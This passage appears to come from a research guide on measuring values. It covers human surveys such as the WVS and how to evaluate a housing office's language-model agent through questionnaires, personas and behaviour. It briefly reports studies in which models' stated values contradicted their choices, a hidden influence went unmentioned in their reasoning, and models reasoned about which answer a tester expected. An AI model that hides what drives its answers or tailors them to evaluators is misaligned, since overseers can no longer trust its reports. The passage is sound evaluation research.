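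Bratt also found a case that the invariance test missed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of 31 countries let people fill in the questionnaire themselves instead of answering an interviewer. Trust fell sharply in those countries and recovered when the interviewers returned, while the other countries had no such drop. Yet in the pandemic round, the test flagged 6.9% of the loadings and intercepts for trust in other people, fewer than in the rounds before and after. The test examines the pattern among the answers, which stays the same if everyone in a country shifts all their answers by a similar amount.

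The twelve questions on emancipative values do not correlate in the same way across countries, so a small difference between two countries' scores on the full index means very little. The data still have some value, because countries' broad rankings on narrower measures hold up fairly well after correction. But this is true only of national averages. Tests that use WVS answers to check whether a language model can imitate individuals, or reproduce the correlations between answers, rely on the patterns that differ between countries.

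A practical response is to check whether the failure affects the conclusion. *Evaluating Sensitivity of Parameters of Interest to Measurement Invariance* (Oberski, 2014) gives a method for estimating how far a result would move if a loading or intercept were free to differ. If English and Spanish speakers in the city differ by 20 points and the correction would change that gap by two, the office can keep the comparison and report both figures.

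### Agreeing and choosing extremes

Some people agree with almost any statement, out of politeness or because it takes less effort. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures in Cross-National Surveys*, distinguishes the random individual errors this can cause, which largely cancel out in a national average, from the effect of a habit most people in the country share, which remains in the average however many people answer.

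The WVS contains an accidental test of this habit. Two of its statements about science and religion favour science and two favour religion, so anyone who agrees strongly with all four is probably agreeing regardless of what they say. Across 60 countries, this tendency alone could account for about a quarter of the differences between countries in how many people thought that religious authorities should interpret the laws in a democracy. How religious a country was could account for 53%. A quarter is too much to ignore, even though the two figures overlap and some people may sincerely admire both science and religion.

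The standard remedy for people's habit of agreeing with statements is to include statements that point in opposite directions. Suppose an applicant's true position is 3 on a five-point scale, and the habit adds one point to every answer. She gives 4 to "danger should come first" and 4 to its opposite. After the analyst reverses the second answer (6 − 4 = 2), her average is 3, which matches her true position. This works less well if people overlook a "not" in the opposite statement.

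Some people choose the ends of a rating scale more often than others, which can make groups with similar views look different. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of people lean towards yes and 40% towards no on a five-point scale. If one group answers with 4s and 2s and the other with 5s and 1s, their averages are close, at 3.2 and 3.4. But the two groups have no answers in common, and 60% of the second group "strongly agrees" while nobody in the first does. Analysts can detect this habit by counting how often people choose the end points on unrelated questions. They can also merge "agree" with "strongly agree", but this removes real differences in how strongly people feel.

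### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

People may answer value surveys by comparing themselves with those around them, which can hide differences between groups. A woman whose neighbours help one another every day may rate herself as only fairly helpful, while a man who helps much less may rate himself higher because nobody in his building talks to anyone. The psychologist Steven Heine and three colleagues named this the reference-group effect in a 2002 article. Experts on both regions agreed that East Asians were more collectivist than North Americans, but the usual rating scales did not show it. The expected difference grew when the researchers changed whom people compared themselves with. People from different cultural backgrounds also differed more when they lived in the same country than when they lived in different ones, as one would expect if sharing a country gave them a more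 similar standard.

This fault is hard to see in the ratings themselves. One warning sign is a ranking of groups that contradicts both their behaviour and the judgement of people who know them well. It helps to ask about specific actions, such as how many times someone looked after a neighbour's child last month. It also helps to have everyone rate the same described person as well as themselves. Suppose Dana and Luis each give themselves a 3 for helpfulness, but Dana gives the described person a 4 and Luis gives that person a 2. Dana then rates herself as less helpful than that person, while Luis rates himself as more helpful, a difference that their self-ratings alone would not show.

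### Fear and the wish to look good

People also adjust their answers to suit whoever may hear them. In the World Values Survey round that began in 2017, 95% of Chinese respondents expressed significant confidence in their government, compared with a world average of 45%. Some may have thought it unwise to express less confidence.

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive opinion without asking anyone to state it. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see three harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government." If the averages are 1.6 and 2.2, the difference of 0.6 suggests that about 60% agree with the sensitive statement.

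Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) ran four list experiments in an online survey in China. On all four measures, direct questions found more support for the regime than the lists did, by 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points. The gap is not always this large in authoritarian states. When Timothy Frye and colleagues used lists in Russia in 2015, they put support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten points of the direct answers. Their trials with harmless statements also suggested that lists may slightly underestimate agreement.

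List experiments need large samples. With 1,000 people split into two halves, and a standard deviation of 0.9 in each half, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, compared with roughly 3 for a direct question. List experiments also produce only a figure for the group, so researchers cannot use them to correct any one person's answer.

Fear can affect the correlations between survey answers as well as the answers themselves. Sokolov imagines a woman in a Muslim-majority country who finds homosexuality as acceptable as divorce but dares to admit only her view of divorce. Her answers would make the two opinions look unrelated.

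Applicants to the housing office have reason to be cautious in their answers, because the office decides whether they get a flat. Luis, an applicant who has waited nine years, might say that waiting time matters most because he thinks somebody at the office will look at his answer. The office can reduce this risk by having an outside organisation run the survey, keeping the answers out of the case files, and telling applicants that it has done both.

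### Opinions made up on the spot

People sometimes answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 65% took the same side in two successive surveys, when coin tosses would have given 50%. If everyone either had a firm view or tossed a coin, only about 30% had a firm view, and half of the other 70% took the same side twice by chance.

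One question Converse asked the same people repeatedly was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. He found that their answers four years apart matched about as well as their answers two years apart. If people were really changing their minds, their answers should have drifted further from the first as time passed. The result is what we would expect if a small group held firm views and the rest guessed each time.

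Christopher Achen disputed this reading in 1975, arguing that much of the instability came from vague questions, so people's opinions were steadier than their answers. If so, averaging answers to several questions should help. When answers to a single question have a correlation of 0.4 from one interview to the next, the average of five equally good questions would reach about 0.77, provided their errors are independent. But averaging also moves people who have no opinion towards the middle, where they look like moderates.

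The housing office could offer "I haven't thought about this" as an answer and ask a few hundred people the same questions again two weeks later. If only 65% give the same answer, the office should not expect a language model to predict individual residents' answers with much more than 65% accuracy. The office also needs this figure before it criticises a model for changing its answers.

### Values and behaviour

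Even an honest and stable answer may be a weak predictor of what a person does. In a 2003 article, Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz linked each of Schwartz's ten values to typical actions. Participants reported how often they did these things, and in some of the studies their partners or peers also reported on them. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviour. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence were weakly related.

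Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms partly explain why some values are more weakly linked to behaviour than others. If everyone feels obliged to help a friend move house, people who care little about helping will turn up too, and will behave much like people who care a lot. The values most weakly linked to behaviour include security and benevolence, which are probably the ones a housing office would most like to know about.

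Behaviour is not always a better guide to people's values than surveys. A man who values patience but shouts at his children may see the shouting as a failure to live up to his values, and software that learned only from his conduct would learn impatience from him. The office therefore has to say whether its agent should match what residents endorse or what they do. To get evidence of both, it can compare survey answers with choices that require some sacrifice, such as whether tenants who say they value mixed neighbourhoods vote for a new shelter on their own street.

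### Why broad values do not set priorities

Suppose 90% of residents rate both "helping those in danger" and "respecting people who wait their turn" as very important. The office is comparing a household that sleeps outdoors and has waited one year with a household that lives in a crowded flat and has waited six. Under the old scoring rule, which gives five points for sleeping outdoors, they tie at six points. If sleeping outdoors earns three points instead, the crowded household wins 6 to 4, and if it earns eight, the crowded household loses 9 to 6. All three rules are consistent with the survey answers.

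Importance ratings don't show how much of one factor people would give up for more of another. How important waiting time seems also depends on the range of waits people have in mind. It matters little if everyone has waited between one and two years, but a great deal if some have waited fifteen. Someone who rates "waiting time" without knowing the range is therefore not judging the kind of case the office has to decide.

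The office could test whether general values are useful to it by giving 300 residents both a general questionnaire and a set of described households to choose between, then checking how well the questionnaire answers predict the choices. If they predict poorly, showing that the agent shares the residents' general values would be almost no evidence about how it should rank applicants.

### Old data and missing people

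The newest complete round of the WVS is the seventh, which interviewed people in 66 countries and territories between 2017 and 2022. The eighth was due to finish in 2026. The World Values Survey Association's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2021 Dataset (Joint EVS/WVS)* (2021) combines WVS data from this period with data from the European Values Study. By December 2026, the seventh round's answers were between four and nine years old. Nearly all of them came before the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are little evidence of how people who have since dealt with AI systems want those systems to treat them.

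Broad values such as religiosity usually change slowly, but opinions on a particular policy can change within a year if rents jump or a scandal breaks. People may also have come to judge need by the office's own points. A careful claim therefore gives the survey date, as in "the model matches what adults in this country said in 2018." To learn what people think now, the office can repeat a few of the old questions and see how much the answers have changed.

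People whom the interviewers never reached are a harder problem, but the office can at least work out how much they could matter. If the survey missed a share q of the population, and a share p of everyone else gave some answer, the true share lies somewhere between

(1 − q)p and (1 − q)p + q

Suppose one household in ten on the waiting list sleeps outdoors and the survey could not reach them, and 40% of the others want danger to come first (both figures are invented). The share for the whole list is then between 36% and 46%, so most households would not put danger first. To find out what the people sleeping outdoors want, the office would have to send interviewers to shelters and day centres.

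### What surveys are still good for

Surveys are most reliable when the same distortion affects both sides of a comparison. If a habit of agreeing adds half a point to a city's average in every round, subtracting one round from the next removes it. Bratt's results support comparing rounds in this way. When he tested trust questions over time within 31 countries, only two countries had more than 20% of their loadings and intercepts flagged as different. The Belgian result and the pandemic round are reasons to keep the wording and interview method the same, and to check for problems even then.

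Large differences are also fairly reliable. If 80% of applicants and 30% of caseworkers want danger to come first, answering habits are unlikely to explain the 50-point gap, though they could easily explain a gap of five. Links between values and other things are often reliable too. Random error in measuring a value usually makes these links look weaker than they are, so a clear link in noisy data is probably at least as strong in reality. Sokolov adds that this holds only if the error is unrelated to whatever the researcher is trying to explain.

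Without a survey, an office will rely on its managers' impressions, which come from a smaller and less typical group of people. Applicants also have even more reason to be careful in front of a manager than in a survey. A short survey about real allocation decisions avoids most problems with translation and abstract wording. If an outside organisation runs it and asks some people twice, the office can also roughly estimate how much fear and guesswork remain in the answers.

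## Asking a machine survey questions

Once the housing office has data on what residents value, it needs comparable data on its agent. The usual method is to give the language model a questionnaire designed for people. This is cheap, and the answers come in the same format as the human data. But a model's answer may change when the tester reorders the options or replaces a word with a synonym, so the office has to work out how much of a score reflects the test rather than the model.

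### Running the survey

The tester starts by choosing questions and deciding whether to reword them. Keeping the original wording allows an exact comparison with people, but the questionnaire may have been in the model's training text. *GYROval* reports that researchers have documented this for Schwartz's portraits. New wording reduces the risk, but then people and the model have answered different questions. Some changes are unavoidable, because a model has no income or health of its own. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026), for example, changed "your life" to "human life".

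The tester next chooses the order of the options and the language. Using only one order assumes that an option's position doesn't affect the model's answer. Putting each of four options in every position once requires four versions of the question, and trying every possible order requires 24. A test in English supports claims only about the model's answers in English. *GYROval* summarises an earlier study in which one model's answers often varied more between languages than different models' answers varied within a language. If a third of applicants write to the office in Spanish, the office should test the agent in Spanish too.

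There are three common ways to read the answer:

- **Option probabilities.** A language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability. The tester looks up the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and divides each by their sum. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) turned such probabilities into value profiles for 106 models. If the four letters have probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the result is 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The other half of the probability, which may have gone to the start of a refusal, disappears from the result.
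- **Sampled answers.** The tester lets the model answer many times and counts the results. This works with commercial models, which rarely reveal their probabilities, but it depends on the "temperature", a setting that controls randomness. At temperature zero, the model nearly always picks the likeliest continuation, so a 51–49 split can look unanimous.
- **Reasoning first.** The model writes out its reasons before it answers. This is closer to how an agent would handle a housing file, but it measures the conclusion of an argument, which may differ from the model's immediate answer.

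Libovický found that the way answers are sampled changes how closely a model seems to match a population.

The tester also needs a rule for refusals. Suppose the agent declines to answer in 300 of 1,000 runs and picks "most danger" in 420. The tester could report 42% of all runs or 60% of the runs with an answer, and these figures support different claims. The tester could also instruct the agent to pick an option, but the result would then describe only what the agent does under that instruction.

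Finally, the tester repeats the survey. Repeating an identical prompt shows only how random the answers are. In one analysis that *GYROval* cites, increasing the repetitions from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. An office with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on different orders and wordings.

### How unstable older models were

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known criticism of these surveys. It examines the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to force a choice.

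When Röttger and colleagues stopped pressing models to choose an answer, four of the ten models never gave a valid one, and even the most compliant did so only 76% of the time. Of 100 sampled invalid answers, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 included arguments for both sides. More forceful prompts, such as those adding "or I will lose my job", led some models to give valid answers and others to stop answering.

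The researchers then asked two models that did comply, GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model, for their opinions in ten slightly different ways. GPT-3.5's answers varied between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral's on 14. Each model's position on the political map moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When the models could write freely but still had to take a side, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral on 23.

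*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the forced format because it makes large comparisons practical, and because other work found that models lean the same way on different political tests. The results from GPT-3.5 and Mistral partly support this, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under all ten wordings. The direction of a model's lean was steadier than its exact position, but comparing a model with residents usually requires the exact position.

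The order of the options caused a different problem. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a large US census survey and read the option probabilities. They measured each model's bias towards the letter A as

A-bias = P(model picks "A") − 1/k

where k is the number of options, and the probability is an average over different orders. With two options, a model that picks "A" 80% of the time has an A-bias of 0.3. Every model had a substantial bias of this kind. After the researchers averaged over the orders, models without instruction training gave nearly equal shares to all the answers. Even GPT-4 was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

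A bias toward one answer position can produce a false match with people. Suppose an agent always picks the first option when the office asks whether danger or waiting time should take priority. Its answers average 50–50 over the two orders, so it appears to represent any evenly divided group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys, where the groups that models seemed to represent best were mostly those whose answers were closest to an even split. Averaging over orders removes the bias from the total, but the office has to look at each order separately to see whether any preference remains.

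Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated such checks on five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked 180 opinion questions, changing only the direction of the scale or whether the model had to reply with a number or with the text of the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their human data. A tester could therefore mistake the effect of a change in format for a difference between national cultures.

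Khan and colleagues also showed how much leaving out a neutral option can change a model's answers. Earlier research had concluded that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. When Khan and colleagues asked it to compare lives in 11 countries, it favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale. The second result shows that the forced answers alone were poor evidence of a deep bias, though it does not prove that GPT-4o would treat everyone equally in practice.

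### Whether current models are steadier

Several tests from 2026 suggest that newer models are less sensitive to wording. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that paraphrases changed the political stances of nine models, including GPT-5, in relatively few cases. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), none of eight models moved more than 8.5 points on a 200-point political scale during a multi-stage role play. Models may also respond more consistently to concrete cases than to questions about themselves. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that wording moderately affected answers to a values questionnaire but had little effect on decisions in described scenarios.

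Option order remains a serious problem for at least some models. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, though they do not specify the versions. They calculated the share of prompt versions that produced a model's most common answer to each question:

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
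|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| New layout | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| New option order | 0.49 | 0.33 |

The opinion score of 0.33 is not much better than the 0.25 that a model would get by always choosing the first of four options, if each option came first equally often.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, the source of the earlier result on opposite statements, also measure how strongly each model favours one end of the scale. If F is its average rating of a set of statements, R its average rating of their opposites, and m the middle of the scale, then

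bias = (F + R)/2 − m

If an agent rates "danger should come first" 4.5 out of 5 and the opposite statement 4.1, its bias is 1.3, because the average rating of 4.3 is 1.3 above the scale's midpoint of 3. On personality tests, this bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models but only 9–16% of the differences between people. It was smaller in commercial models than in open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, but even Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 had clearly unstable profiles. The tests covered personality and attitudes to risk, so the exact figures may not hold for values.

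Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found the clearest improvement over time. They offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a certain amount, and found the amount at which each model switched. Across 15 OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, the switching point generally became less sensitive to how they asked. For the latest OpenAI, Google and xAI models in the study, changes to the prompt moved it by less than 0.2 tokens. For Claude Opus 5, showing the offers together or separately moved it by about 1.5. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its figures measure spread, so a higher number means less stability.)

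This improvement may not extend to questions about values. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models increasingly calculate the gamble's average payoff, which is 10 tokens regardless of wording, but nobody can calculate whether six years of waiting outweigh a year of sleeping outdoors. When the researchers used realistic scenarios that left it unclear which principle applied, small changes to the prompt had more effect.

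Changing the task also affects a model's answers more than changing the wording does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, either with no context or while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. In one experiment, they compared 15 countries on traits such as how interesting their culture is. The choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest model the least. In another experiment, the rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in different regions, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. The housing office should therefore ask its questions with the agent's real instructions in place.

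Rankings of models seem to be more stable than their scores. In *GYROval*, 20 models kept broadly the same order across topics and roles, even when scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. Stable rankings would help an office choose the more secular of two models, but not judge whether either was as secular as the city's residents.

### Answering as a member of a group

In persona prompting, the tester tells the model to answer as a particular person or group. The office might write, "You are a 68-year-old tenant who has waited six years for a larger flat. Who should get the next one?" Some researchers hope to replace or supplement survey respondents this way. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) calls this the "silicon sampling" hypothesis.

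When a prompt tells a model to answer a survey question as a particular kind of tenant, the answer is evidence of how the model portrays such tenants. It doesn't show the model's default position, because the prompt assigned a perspective. It is evidence of what tenants think only if someone has checked similar answers against those of real tenants. Persona prompting is still the natural way to test steerable pluralism, the ability to follow a stated perspective.

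Older models were bad at answering survey questions as people from a given country would. Khan and colleagues asked five models to answer as people from 15 countries. On average, the gap between the models' answers and the human answers was 6.1 times the gap between the human answers from different countries. An automatically improved prompt reduced this to 1.9 times, but the answers of people from another country were still closer than the model's.

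Some recent models answer very consistently when given the same persona repeatedly. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash answered two survey questions from the same respondent profiles ten times. Agreement between runs was at least 0.97 for both models, where 1 is perfect, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other. Consistent answers can still be wrong, however. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that models answered a security survey consistently but matched human experts poorly. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) found that personas' answers also vary systematically between prompts with the same meaning. Using a stronger model does not always help. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found more stereotyped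 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 than from the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The office could reasonably use personas to find confusing questions before it surveys real tenants, but it should not use them in place of the tenants.

### Whether a model has an opinion to measure

Some critics think that no amount of careful testing can help, because a model has no opinion for a survey to find. Their argument goes roughly like this:

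1. An opinion is a position that belongs to whoever holds it and stays much the same however someone asks about it.
2. A language model can continue a text in the voice of many different characters.
3. The prompt determines which character answers, so the answer belongs to that character and not to the model.
4. The model therefore has no opinion of its own to measure.

The second premise is hard to deny, since persona prompting depends on it. The third is weaker. Röttger and colleagues trace the idea that models play roles to work by Murray Shanahan and others on models that had only learned to predict text. Developers now train most models further to behave in a particular way by default. In the Political Compass study, the models answered some statements the same way under every wording but changed their answers to others, so the third premise seems true of only some questions.

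Others reply that stable dispositions are enough for an opinion. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism, the view that believing or desiring something means being disposed to behave, and perhaps to think or feel, in suitable ways across many situations. On versions that require only behaviour, a model has an opinion if it favours households in danger no matter how someone asks the question, whatever happens inside it.

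Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a similar idea for factual beliefs. They asked models about the same case, such as whether a patient had kidney disease, in 16 ways, including a request for a probability, a bet and a decision. They checked whether a single number, the model's inferred degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For highly capable models, it usually put cases in the right order 80–95% of the time. This is good evidence that something stable lies behind these models' answers, though factual beliefs may be more stable than values.

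The disposition also has to follow the content of the options when the tester moves or reverses them, because a model that always picks "A" has a stable disposition too. Meyer and colleagues found that the biases they measured were stable within each model. The agent doesn't have to be perfectly consistent, since many people in Converse's surveys changed sides between interviews. If the agent passes, the office can say that the agent consistently favours one answer, without deciding whether it believes anything. If the agent fails, the office should report that it has no stable answer to that question.

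### Checks before any comparison with people

Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, so that they cannot choose the format with the most convenient result. The housing office can do the same by writing down its questions, prompts and pass marks before it sees any answers. Each question should then pass five checks:

1. **Reordering.** Put every option in every position equally often, and change the labels separately. The most common answer should stay the same in each order.
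2. **Paraphrase.** Use about ten wordings, and include the opposite statement where there is one. The agent should not agree with both.
3. **Translation.** Have native speakers check the question in every language that applicants use. A change of language should not move the answers much more than a paraphrase does.
4. **Repetition.** Ask each version several times, on different days and at the temperature the office will use. Record the model's exact version, and repeat the checks when it changes.
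5. **Open-ended version.** Let the agent answer freely, and have two people who haven't seen its multiple-choice answers classify the text. *STONIC* (2026) warns against averaging ratings, choices and free writing into one profile, because a model may favour different values in each. If they disagree, the office should report them separately.

If 12 of its 40 questions fail, the office can compare the agent with residents on the other 28, but it should also publish the 12 that failed. Those may well be the hardest questions about who gets a flat, and the agent would still have to handle them in real cases.

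## Inferring a system's values from what it does

An agent can answer a questionnaire consistently and still rank applicants by a criterion that appears in none of its answers. The housing office has to look at the agent's rankings, advice and letters to find out what the agent favours in practice.

### Intended, embodied and realised values

In 2020, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguished between the values that designers intend, the values that a technology embodies and the values that its actual use realises. A technology embodies a value if its designers aimed for that value and their design serves it when people use the technology properly. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers built it to stop floods and it stops them. A bread knife does not embody killing, even though it can kill someone, because nobody designed it for that.

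Suppose the city council wants households in danger to come first, and the office writes this into the agent's instructions. If the agent still mostly rewards long, well-written applications, the council's value is intended but not embodied, and better instructions might correct the ranking. If the agent follows the instruction and puts people who sleep outdoors at the top of the list, it embodies the value. The office could still fail to realise the value by sending its offers by post to people who have no address, and better instructions to the agent would not fix that.

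An agent that rewards good writing puts applicants who write badly at a disadvantage, although nobody intended it to. Van de Poel's definition does not count such an unintended preference as embodied in the agent. An evaluator therefore has to measure enacted values, which are whatever the system's outputs and decisions favour, intended or not.

### The gap between words and acts

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested seven language models on 56 of Schwartz's values in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or work in India. They first asked each model whether it agreed with a value. In a separate prompt, they had it choose between two actions, one expressing the value and one going against it. GPT-4o's choice contradicted its first answer in 14% of the 7,392 cases and GPT-3.5's in 19%, with the other models in between.

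These figures look mild, but the researchers call the gap substantial because they rely mainly on another measure, the F1 score. Here it covers only the values that a model rejects:

F1 = 2 × (values rejected both times) / (values rejected in words + values rejected in choices)

The average F1 scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, a model that rejected 20 of 100 values in words and 20 in its choices, with 12 in common, would have an F1 score of 24/40 = 0.6. Its words and choices would agree on 84 of the 100 values, but two unrelated sets of 20 rejections would agree on about 68 by chance. So for most of the models, the statements probably gave some information about the choices, but not much.

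The direction of the contradictions also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 usually endorsed a value and then chose the action against it, while GPT-3.5 nearly always rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Some contradictions may come from the wording of the actions. For example, one model endorsed loyalty but always chose to criticise members of its religious group instead of supporting them, although many loyal people would also choose to criticise.

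Later tests came closer to real behaviour than asking a model to pick an action from a list. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models perform the tasks they chose, and found that their preferences were similar. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) had four models write advice to people facing everyday dilemmas. Each model also stated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values, and a judge model labelled the values in the advice. The match between the stated values and the labels, measured by a three-way version of F1, was between 0.44 and 0.48, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. Reasoning before answering lowered the match for three of the four models and raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash. The judge's agreement with human labels was only fairly good (a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance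 and 1 is perfect), so labelling errors probably account for part of the mismatch.

*Knowing But Not Doing* compared the values that 47 Americans and ten models reported on Schwartz's portrait questionnaire with the choices they made in dilemmas taken from Reddit. The correlation was 0.41 for the people and 0.32 for the models, so in both groups the answers only partly matched the choices. An evaluator therefore cannot use a questionnaire in place of a system's decisions.

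*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that frontier models are getting better at predicting what AI assistants in general will do, but no better at recognising what is distinctive about themselves. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. So if the agent tells the office that it puts danger first, that answer is mostly evidence of what a typical AI model would do.

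A model's written reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. According to *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user mentioned an investment in Anthropic, their developer, than when the user mentioned one in OpenAI. This influence did not appear in their answers or reasoning. Changing one detail and comparing the answers revealed it, and the office can run the same test by changing one line of an applicant's file.

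Such tests should use the agent's real set-up. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that Chinese models' answers to political questions typically became less favourable to the Chinese government when the models ran inside software for coding agents. When the test forced yes-or-no answers, the models also reasoned more often about which answer the tester expected.

### Values in real conversations

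Developers can also study their models outside tests, because they have logs of real use. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in February 2025. They counted as a value any normative consideration that seemed to influence a response, such as "human wellbeing" or "factual accuracy". The method had four steps:

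1. A language model separated responses that relied mainly on facts from those that required interpretation. The second group, 308,210 conversations or 44% of the total, went on to the next step.
2. Claude named the values in each response, including ones that the response only implied. For example, advice to reshape an unsatisfying job might get the label "personal agency".
3. To protect privacy, the system left out personal details and dropped labels that came from only one or a few conversations.
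4. An algorithm grouped the resulting 3,307 values by meaning into 266 clusters, then 26, then 5, and the researchers edited the names.

The values Claude expressed most often were helpfulness and professionalism, each in about 23% of the conversations, followed by transparency in 17%. Other values depended on the task, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice. When a user expressed a value and Claude responded supportively, Claude expressed the same value about a fifth of the time. This makes raw counts hard to interpret, because a change in the users can look like a change in the model.

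Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, reduces this problem by controlling statistically for each conversation's task, topic and user values. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339, and Claude marked each one as present or absent in 309,815 conversations, split equally among three models and 20 languages. They then looked for values that tend to appear together, much as Inglehart and Welzel had done with survey answers, and found four axes:

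- **Deference or caution:** accommodating what the user wants, or guarding against risks.
- **Warmth or rigour:** encouraging the user, or stressing accuracy.
- **Depth or brevity:** explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked.
- **Candour or execution:** being open about uncertainty, or producing a polished and confident answer.

Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference, warmth and brevity. Opus 4.7 leaned most towards caution and depth, and Opus 4.6 tended to be rigorous and brief. The differences were small. On the axis from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were 0.38 standard deviations apart. If positions on this axis follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ.

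Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. Applicants with equal chances of getting a flat could likewise come away more or less hopeful depending on their language. It is not yet clear how much of this variation speakers of each language would want. The axes explain only 15% of the variation that remained after the controls, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

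In both studies, Claude labelled responses from its own family of models. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be inclined to find helpfulness, which its training emphasised, but may also be better at recognising the principles behind a response. Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time. However, approving a plausible label is easier than arriving at the same one independently, and reviewers who see Claude's labels may not notice values it missed.

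The difference between languages could also come from Claude's labeling. If Claude mistakes ordinary Hindi politeness for warmth, it will find warmth in Hindi responses no matter which model wrote them. To check this, bilingual people and another company's model could label a few hundred of the same conversations without seeing Claude's labels. If they found the same gap between Hindi and Russian, the gap would probably be real.

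The housing office could analyse its own agent's letters this way, but it would learn mostly about their tone, which can be warm even in a letter refusing someone a flat.

### Trade-offs put to several models

Ordinary conversations rarely force a model to give up one value for another. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) therefore drew random pairs from the same list of 3,307 values and had models write requests that set one value against the other. In one request, a user wants to promise the company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers gave more than 300,000 requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

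For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it. An automated process then matched the models' answers to the scale. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the 12 scores, using whichever of the two values divided the models more. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when half the models score 5 and half score 2.

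Most of the models gave substantially different responses to more than 70,000 requests. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. All of these models are now at least a year old, so newer ones may show a different pattern. The requests were deliberately difficult, so the counts don't measure how often models disagree in everyday use.

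Disagreement among models helped find gaps in their developer's own rules. Judge models found that all five OpenAI models broke OpenAI's published guidelines on 1.1% of random requests, but on 5.1% of requests where the five disagreed strongly. The judges agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of 0.42), partly because they read the guidelines differently. For example, one objected to a home-school science course that left out evolution, while another found it acceptable.

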